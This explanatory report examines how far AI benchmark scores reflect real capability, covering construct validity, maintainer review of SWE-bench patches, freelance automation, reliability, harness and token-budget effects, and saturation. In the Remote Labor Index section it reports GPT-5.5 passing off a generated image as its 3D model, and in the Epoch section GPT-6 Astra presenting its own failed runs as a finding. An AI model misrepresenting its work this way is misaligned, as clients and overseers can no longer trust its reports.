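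Freiesleben considers this too much to ask of current research. Research on the inner workings of language models has found mechanisms for narrow functions, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing that corresponds to reasoning as a whole. A strict follower of Borsboom and colleagues might conclude that nobody should claim to measure reasoning in models. Freiesleben rejects that conclusion because words like "reasoning" can help predict what a model will do, whatever happens inside it.

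The causal account does guard against the mistake of inferring a shared ability from correlated scores. In Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where developers improve many separate abilities at once, GPQA-Diamond and a syllogism test could correlate even if they had no ability in common. Researchers could run an experiment to help tell whether the tests share an ability, without having to find reasoning inside the model. They could train one copy of a model on logic puzzles and another on chemistry facts, then see which copy improved more on GPQA-Diamond.

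### A review of 445 benchmarks

Few benchmark papers describe what they measure in this much detail. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Keywords narrowed these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

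The reviewers filled in a questionnaire about each paper's *phenomenon* (the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure), the *task* the model has to do, the *metric* that turns answers into a score, and the *claims* based on the results. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key.

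| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of the phenomenon | 21.8% |
| Contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Items chosen at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Items reused from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Items from human exams and other existing sources | 38.2% |
| No evidence offered for construct validity | 46.6% |
| No uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 84.0% |

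In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article about the review, Bean, Hafner and colleagues explain that AI researchers used to measure clear-cut abilities, such as recognising handwritten digits, and now try to measure vague ones, such as "reasoning" and "harmlessness". People who disagree about what harmlessness is will disagree about how to test it, however carefully someone writes the test items.

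Choosing items for convenience undermines a benchmark more directly. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how it would do on similar problems with larger numbers. Reusing items can also turn an idiosyncratic flaw into a systematic one.

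The review counts weaknesses in design and doesn't measure how far any score is wrong. A benchmark with a vague definition might still rank models correctly. A precise definition doesn't rule out a faulty answer key. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at one of the conferences, so its percentages don't describe the benchmarks that matter most to developers. The coding involved judgement too. When two people independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

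More reassuringly, the reviewers judged that the claims fitted the definition's scope in 435 cases and went beyond it in only 18. Benchmark developers seem to be fairly careful about the conclusions they draw in their own papers, at least relative to the definitions they chose. When Bean and colleagues applied their recommendations to GSM8K, they found it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but were less satisfied where its developers extended their interpretation from mathematics problems to logical reasoning.

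### What developers say benchmarks measure

Most people hear about benchmark scores from companies releasing a model. Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of just one model. The most popular was that year's AIME, followed by GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

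Developers don't agree about what these benchmarks measure. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning. xAI first used it to show coding ability and later to show "cost-efficient intelligence". Even if the problems and scores were identical, a reader would draw different conclusions about the model from each label.

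The papers that introduce benchmarks can be vague too. Baack and colleagues read the papers behind five of the most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, including GPQA-Diamond, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. All five distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the difference. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam use questions whose answers are hard to find online to try to test more than retrieval.

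Baack and colleagues object that this confuses scarce information with difficult reasoning. The melting point of an obscure compound may be impossible to find with a search engine, yet a model that saw it once in training needs only to remember it. A logic puzzle may require many steps of reasoning even if its answer is on a hundred websites. Making answers hard to find keeps a model from simply looking them up, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer.

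Benchmarks also cover a narrower range of subjects than their labels suggest. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. MMMU and MMLU-Pro are meant to track progress towards "Expert AGI", which means matching at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but both cover a much narrower range.

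The study covers only the main announcements from a single year, and developers may have described the benchmarks more carefully in their technical documents. One researcher did the initial classification, although the others reviewed it.

### Can a set of tasks stand for general ability?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no benchmark can measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He walks through rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

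They start from the fact that a benchmark, whatever its name, is a particular dataset with a finite number of tasks and a particular way of scoring them. A general ability, such as understanding language, applies to an open-ended range of situations. Understanding a sentence can depend on almost any fact about the world, so nobody could write a complete list of what to test.

A finite set might still be a good sample, but Raji and colleagues argue that the well-known "general" benchmarks weren't assembled as samples of anything. They examine ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a group of language tasks. No theory of vision or language guided what went into either one. ImageNet took its categories from a dictionary-like database that other researchers had built for another purpose. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them down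 largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats.

Their next premise is that every dataset reflects the circumstances in which people made it. About 45% of the images in one version of ImageNet came from the United States, and only about 1% from China. GLUE tests English, although its name refers to language in general. They think enlarging a dataset wouldn't help, because it would still cover only part of the world.

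They conclude that success on such a benchmark shows only an ability to do its tasks. Treating it as evidence of a broader ability can do harm, because researchers end up pursuing small improvements on an arbitrary target and companies use the scores as advertising. In 2021, for example, Microsoft described a model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as a milestone towards general AI.

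A measurement can be informative without being exhaustive. Pollsters, for example, interview a thousand people to estimate the opinions of millions. Raji and colleagues accept part of this, saying they don't deny that such benchmarks are useful. Their conclusion can't rest only on benchmarks being finite, because polls are finite too. It depends more on how people choose the tasks, since a pollster can draw names at random from a list of voters, but nobody has a list of all the tasks that require intelligence.

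A small measurement can tell us about something larger even without random sampling. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the thermometer, which registers only the expansion of a little mercury. People first trusted it because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. They came to trust it more than their own senses because its readings followed regular laws. For example, a given material melted at nearly the same reading each time. Physicists eventually explained why. People could come to trust a benchmark with an arbitrary choice of tasks in a similar way, if its scores reliably predicted performance on tasks it didn't contain.

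Benchmarks have passed an easy version of this test. Ho and colleagues predicted withheld scores from scores on other benchmarks, which would have been impossible if each benchmark gave no information beyond its own tasks. So Raji and colleagues' conclusion is too strong if it rules out any inference from one set of tasks to another. But the withheld scores also came from benchmarks, built by similar people from similar materials, so predicting them is weaker evidence about how models perform outside benchmarks.

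The argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that a high average proves general intelligence, or that a high-scoring model will be competent at every task a person might think of, but little reason to doubt that a model with much higher scores across dozens of benchmarks is more capable at most tasks of the kinds they cover. Raji and colleagues prefer benchmarks for specific, practical tasks, along with methods such as audits and error analysis, which can reveal failures that an average score conceals.

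### Giving human tests to models

Many benchmarks use questions from human exams, but a passing score may not mean the same thing for a model as it does for a person. Someone who passes a medical licensing exam probably knows enough medicine to begin practising, while a model that gives exactly the same answers may not be equally prepared.

Exams for people can be short because examiners can assume a lot about the candidates, for example that someone who understands a question in one wording will nearly always understand it in another. Language models can give a different answer when the wording changes, as Bean and colleagues note, so a test that doesn't vary the wording may miss a weakness that matters in practice.

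How well an exam score predicts a skill the exam doesn't test depends on the correlation between them, which may differ between people and models. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 among people. If the relationship is linear, a person who scores two standard deviations above average on the exam will typically be 1.2 standard deviations above average in the other skill (0.6 × 2). If the correlation among models is only 0.1, a model that scores two standard deviations above the average model would be expected to be just 0.2 standard deviations above it in that skill. The average model might also be far better or worse at the skill than the average person, and the correlation doesn't measure that difference.

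Abilities are connected differently in models than in people, which is why many models could do well on GPQA-Diamond and badly on visual puzzles. Krakauer's large first component suggests that the connections are not necessarily weaker in models. But correlations found in people have to be measured again in models before anyone can rely on them.

A task can draw on different abilities in people and in models. Psychologists test working memory by reading out a list of digits and asking the person to repeat it. The person has to hold the digits in mind, whereas a model usually receives the whole list as text and can copy it. Standard intelligence tests may also appear in a model's training data, in which case, as Freiesleben points out, they may measure memory of the answers.

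Freiesleben nevertheless recommends starting from theories of human ability, because people who read that a model is good at "reasoning" will understand the word as they would for a person. He cites studies that suggest models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, contrary to what the human theory predicts. He would first suspect the benchmarks, since their designers have only begun to adopt the standards of psychological testing. If better tests gave the same result, researchers would have to change the theory. "Reasoning" would then mean something different for models than for people, and readers could no longer assume that a model with a high reasoning score was also good at keeping track of a long list of instructions.

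## Do high scores carry over to real work?

Researchers can test whether benchmark scores carry over to real work without first agreeing on what "reasoning" means. They give a model's work to someone who would judge it as its real recipient would, such as the maintainer of a software project or a person standing in for a paying client, and record how often that person accepts it.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

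In March 2026, METR tested the natural reading of a SWE-bench Verified score, which is that a model scoring 60% can resolve 60% of the issues in real software projects. The benchmark only requires a patch to pass hidden tests, but in a real project a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the official code.

METR had four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects review 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the 500 issues. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which projects usually require, so the review was lenient in that respect.

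Maintainers don't always agree about what counts as good code. To measure how often they would reject acceptable work, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches for these issues, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

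The adjusted scores averaged 24 points below the automated test scores, and the unadjusted scores averaged 35 points below. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 68% acceptance rate comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars leave out. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true rate were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since their own projects had merged them. If recognising them made the maintainers more generous, both the 68% and the gap are too high.

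METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated tests. It checked this with 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed. This is hard to reconcile with Aggarwal and Hu's finding that 23% of the benchmark's items have overly strict tests. The discrepancy may be partly because maintainers apply a higher standard, so they can reject a patch for its style even if the test it failed was too strict. METR's sample was also small and not random.

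### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs of their own. Others fixed it but broke something else. The rest worked but had poor code quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

If a patch passes the tests without fixing the issue, the tests are too weak, and the score is wrong even as a measure of working code. If a patch works but is badly written, the score is right to count it as working code, and the mistake is to read the score as a rate of mergeable code. Much of the improvement between models was in quality. Claude Opus 4 passed maintainer review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality, which a test suite can't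 detect.

Models with similar test results also differed in code quality. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of issues (61 and 60), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

The gap may have widened over time, though the evidence is weak. Scores from the automated tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the gap appeared to narrow.

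METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments on a rejected patch and revises it. METR thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the quality problems. It also accepts that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, and objects only to treating them as decisive evidence of usefulness. The study therefore shows what happens when someone submits a model's first attempt without checking it. Benchmarks grade such attempts, but most programmers do not work this way.

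### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to many other kinds of work. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected 240 projects, mostly by paying freelancers on Upwork for samples of past jobs. Each project consists of a written brief, any files the freelancer needed and the finished work. One job was to make a 3D model and animations of a set of earbuds, and another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours.

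An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people compare it with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every requirement and still look unprofessional.

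In October 2025, Manus, the best of six agents, automated 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Nearly half of all the AI deliverables were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, writing and simple data graphics.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because judges who reject nearly everything will usually agree anyway. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. The team also rechecked every deliverable the judges had accepted, which is more reassuring.

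The best score has risen steeply since then:

| Results published | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The latest figure, from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), corresponds to about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI releases closely, cites this result in the review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) as proof that Fable 5.2 can do work that was previously impossible for AI.

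Part of the increase comes from better harnesses. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had only an hour per project and little relevant software. By mid-2026, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But the harness can't explain the whole increase, because Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after an early round of upgrades that included a much longer time limit. In the mid-2026 tests, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8% with broadly the same resources, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50.

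### Were the benchmark gains hollow?

The automation rate on the index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months as benchmark scores went on rising. If those scores had come mainly from leaked questions and practice at taking tests, the rate should have stayed near zero. In late 2025, the index had looked like strong evidence that progress on benchmarks was hollow, because leading models could answer graduate-level science questions and repair most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified but failed at least 97% of ordinary freelance projects. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, also holds the record for freelance projects.

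Real progress can remain invisible for a long time on a test that only accepts finished work. Suppose a project has 20 parts, a model gets each part right with probability q, and the client accepts the project only if every part is right. If the parts are independent,

P(accepted) = q²⁰

If q rises from 0.83 to 0.96, the automation rate, or the share of projects the client accepts, rises from 2.4% to 44%. A benchmark that graded the parts separately would show an improvement of only 13 points. Real projects don't divide up so neatly, but there were signs in 2025 of progress that the automation rate didn't show. When judges compared two AI versions of a project and chose the one closer to being acceptable, newer models generally beat older ones, even though nearly all the work failed.

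The index is itself a benchmark, so some of the rise could come from training aimed at benchmarks. Memorisation is unlikely because 230 of the 240 projects are private. Human judges are also harder to deceive than a test suite. In a project that required a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of what was supposed to be its 3D model, but the actual model was crude and untextured.

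An AI judge would probably have missed this. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its average score matched the human judges' on four earlier models. It then scored newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% from people. Its ranking of the models still agreed closely with the human ranking. METR also found that test suites passed more work than maintainers would accept, which suggests that automated grading tends to overstate how much of a model's work people would accept.

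The record of 41.3% also leaves most projects unfinished, and it applies to a particular selection of work. The team left out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and those whose results take time to appear. Brand and Burnham compare the index with two other benchmarks of economically valuable work, and the best scores in February 2026 were very different:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average time for a professional | Best score |
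|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly visual and audio projects | 29 hours | 4% |

The scores aren't directly comparable, since GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use people to compare the AI's work with a professional's, while APEX-Agents uses an AI judge with a checklist. Still, scores for "real work" that month ranged from 4% to 74%. Task length doesn't explain the gap, since APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but a middling score, and the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer. Brand and Burnham note that visual work was a weak point for models.

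All three benchmarks give the model fixed instructions and grade its output. Employees usually have to find out what the client or manager wants, ask questions and keep the company's other plans in mind. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even a model with a perfect score would not replace the people in these jobs, though they would spend more of their time delegating and checking work.

### Good work that still needs fixing

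In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. They graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision.

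The models often made errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too small a token budget (a limit on how much text they could produce), so 22% of runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, but put so much into its chart that the message was hard to find. The models did better when the task was clearly defined, as in coding.

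A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI could take over 65% of the work, because the missing requirements may be the hardest ones and somebody has to find the mistakes. The score also understates progress in one respect, because removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average down. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the newest and the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index, and none met the standard.

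### More code but few extra releases

Economic data offer another way to check benchmark scores. If models are as capable as their scores imply, the people who use them should be getting more done. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

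Some of the extra code may have been worthless, since METR's maintainers would have turned down a lot of code that passed its tests. But even if most of it was useful, a large increase in code could produce only a small increase in releases, because writing code is only part of making software. People still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it with users and fix what they find.

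Suppose coding takes up a share s of the work on each release, AI makes coding f times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases is then multiplied by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

An increase of 180% means f is 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, the formula gives 1.30, or 30% more releases. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56%. This is an illustration, since the real value of s is unknown and 180% is the largest effect found, but it shows that the two percentages are compatible with highly capable models. Downloads also depend on how much time people have to try new software, which doesn't increase just because programmers are writing more of it.

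Capability can also have little economic effect until it crosses a threshold. If an employee has to check every line of an AI-written report and repair a third of it, using AI may save little time. If the next model's reports need no repairs, the employee can hand over the whole task. Hong and colleagues expect the economic impact to grow as more tasks cross this threshold. An earlier METR study, from the first half of 2025, found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models at the time could already complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

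AI may also change what people pay for, which a count of finished products would not show. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have an interest in a positive result. Even so, a change in the kind of work clients request also makes it harder to estimate AI's capability from its economic effect.

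Economic data are therefore a poor test of benchmark scores. But they do contradict the careless assumption that a business will double its output if a model doubles its score or doubles the speed of one step in the work.

### Getting easy questions right every time

A model that usually succeeds may still be unsuitable for a job in which every mistake is costly. Most benchmarks report the average share of attempts that succeed, often called *pass@1*. One model with a pass@1 of 97% might always fail the same 3% of questions, while another might have a 3% chance of getting any question wrong each time it tries. The first model will answer 97% of the questions correctly four times in a row. The second will do so for only 89% (0.97⁴), and for 74% if it needs ten correct answers in a row.

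Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured this kind of reliability in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). Their benchmark, released in November 2026, has 544 prompts that most people would find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the strictest score counts a family only if the model is consistently right across variants and repeated attempts.

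The five best of the 18 models had a pass@1 of 96–98% and scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. On the strictest score they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. The difference was far larger for weaker models. All 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compare in detail scored at least 98.5% when one success was enough, but the least reliable scored 18.6% when it had to be right every time.

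These models can evidently do nearly all the tasks, so most of their failures are lapses. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason longer helped much less with images than with text.

Models probably fail more often on the exam than on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. The five were two Google models, two Anthropic models and one OpenAI model, all released before the exam. If later models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, this selection may have given OpenAI's newest models a slight advantage, though this is probably small compared with the overall gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently.

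A pass@1 of 97% is an accurate average even if the model is unreliable, but users who want to leave a model unsupervised need to know how likely it is to get every step right. That likelihood falls further below the average as the number of steps grows, as in the freelance project with 20 parts, unless the model notices and corrects its own mistakes. Unreliability matters less when mistakes are easy to spot. A programmer can run code that works 97% of the time and see when it fails, while someone who asks for 100 figures from a set of invoices may have to check them all to find the three wrong ones.

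### Achievements outside benchmarks

Some of the strongest evidence of capability comes from work that nobody designed as a test. On 23 November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to connect all the points in a network at the lowest total cost, as an electricity company might when linking a group of towns. The algorithm makes no random choices and runs in linear time, so its computing time grows in proportion to the size of the network. For decades, researchers had not known whether such an algorithm existed. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

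A few months earlier, Claude had translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Jarred Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that translating the program's roughly 535,000 lines took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

Several objections to benchmark scores don't apply to these achievements. The spanning-tree algorithm can't have leaked into the training data, because nobody had found it. A model can't succeed by reading an answer key or tampering with a grader, because the proof that the algorithm works has to convince experts. The Bun translation was a large project that Bun's developers wanted for its own sake. Both cases need explaining if models can only repeat solutions they have seen or complete small tasks.

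Publicised successes don't show how often models succeed, because people seldom count the failures. If AI solved five famous problems, the news would look much the same whether researchers had tried it on ten problems or ten thousand, but the success rate would be 50% in the first case and 0.05% in the second. People also choose which problems to give a model, and some suit it well. For example, translating a program is easier to check than writing a new one, because the original shows what the translation should do. It is also hard to separate the model's contribution from that of the people involved, although Khanna, Putterman and Song say theirs was small.

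The same caution applies to the achievements developers announce. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, solved two open problems in black hole physics and wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Such achievements set a lower bound on the model's best performance. Estimating its performance on a typical task requires a set of tasks that people chose before they knew the results, and on Epoch's tasks Fable 5.2 was among the six models that fell short of the standard for an employee.

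## When do scores understate what a model can do?

Benchmark scores can be too low, although most critics think they are too high. A model that fails an item might have passed it with better tools, a larger budget or a second attempt. Getting a model's best performance is called *elicitation*, and testers differ greatly in how much of it they do. Scores can also stop reflecting progress when models become too good for a test.

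### Changing the harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model when leading models do long tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is almost twice the 4.9-point spread among the six best models in the standard harness. Zhang and colleagues took these figures from other people's leaderboards and company reports.

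Liu and Han (2026) point out in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that most such comparisons rely on a single run in each harness. Other researchers had run the same setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified and got scores up to 6 points apart. To separate the harness's effect from chance, Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and also repeated some runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest items, a typical repeat changed the result on 13% of items, from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 items, they could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses.

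There were exceptions. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, a harness called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on the larger set, probably because it didn't let the model continue when a reply reached the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, and all but one failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the other harnesses on the hardest items, so no harness was best for every model.

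Harness effects may have shrunk as models improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects SWE-bench Verified scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, that range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness. The scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%, even though they cover two models. Larger effects in recent work often come from small samples. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test by 27 points, but this was a difference of 4 tasks out of 15, and simply rerunning another model moved its score by 13 points.

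To see a model at its best, a tester might try several harnesses and report the highest score. This can overstate what the model can do, because the highest score is partly luck. If three harnesses are equally good and chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the three scores will be about 1.3 points too high on average. The tester can avoid this by running the model again in the chosen harness and reporting the new score.

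### More tokens and more attempts

Testers usually limit how many tokens (word fragments) a model can read and write during a task, mainly to save money. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI raised these limits for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also let the models submit more than one answer, and in half the runs the model got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. They then compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together had the same token budget.

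| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
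| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The gains are percentage points averaged over the models. They overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figures are rough because they come from only 12 problems.

The larger budget made little difference on the two software benchmarks because testers already tend to allow many tokens on them. A limit of 1 million tokens would understate capability much more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on these benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

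Some of the gains from resubmitting would be hard to use in practice. McFadyen and colleagues gave full credit if any of a model's answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether its answer was right, but only 9.3 without that feedback. A programmer can provide similar feedback by running tests, but a person can't provide it when asking a question that nobody has answered.

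### Which budget shows the real capability?

If a score keeps rising with the budget, no single number is "the" capability. AISI recommends reporting a curve that shows the score at each budget, and treating a score from the rising part of the curve as a lower bound. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate:

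success rate = a + b × log₂(budget)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the budget, each of which would add an average of 5.4 points. The success rate must level off before 100%, but in AISI's tests it was still rising at high budgets. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

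A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. One AISI test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

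Unlimited attempts with feedback would make capability meaningless. On a question with four options, a model that learns after each guess whether it was right will pass by the fourth guess, whatever it knows. The right budget depends on what someone wants to find out. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know what a well-funded group could do with a model, while a small business needs to know what the model can do for a few dollars.

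Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, measures *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $10 and one in five succeeds, each success costs $50. As the token budget rises, the cost per success should first fall, because more attempts succeed, and then rise, when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that fail anyway. High budgets aren't necessarily expensive, since the average attempt cost about $10 at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens.

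### Saturated benchmarks

A larger budget can't reveal much on a test where models already get almost everything right. GSM8K, for example, can't distinguish a model that has just mastered school arithmetic from one that can also prove new theorems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone could expect. If the top models are indistinguishable at a lower level, the paper calls the benchmark *stagnated*, because better models may again get distinguishable scores.

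Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with SE, and approaches 0 as the difference grows. Of 60 text-based benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

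The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how noise is estimated. The saturation index uses the square root of the number of items, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 88% on a 500-item benchmark. The index treats the benchmark as having about 22 items and comes out at 0.96. Using all 500 items would give 0.36, which the paper classes as moderate. In the paper's own check using the full number of items, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The others must have moved to a less saturated category, since more items can only lower the index.

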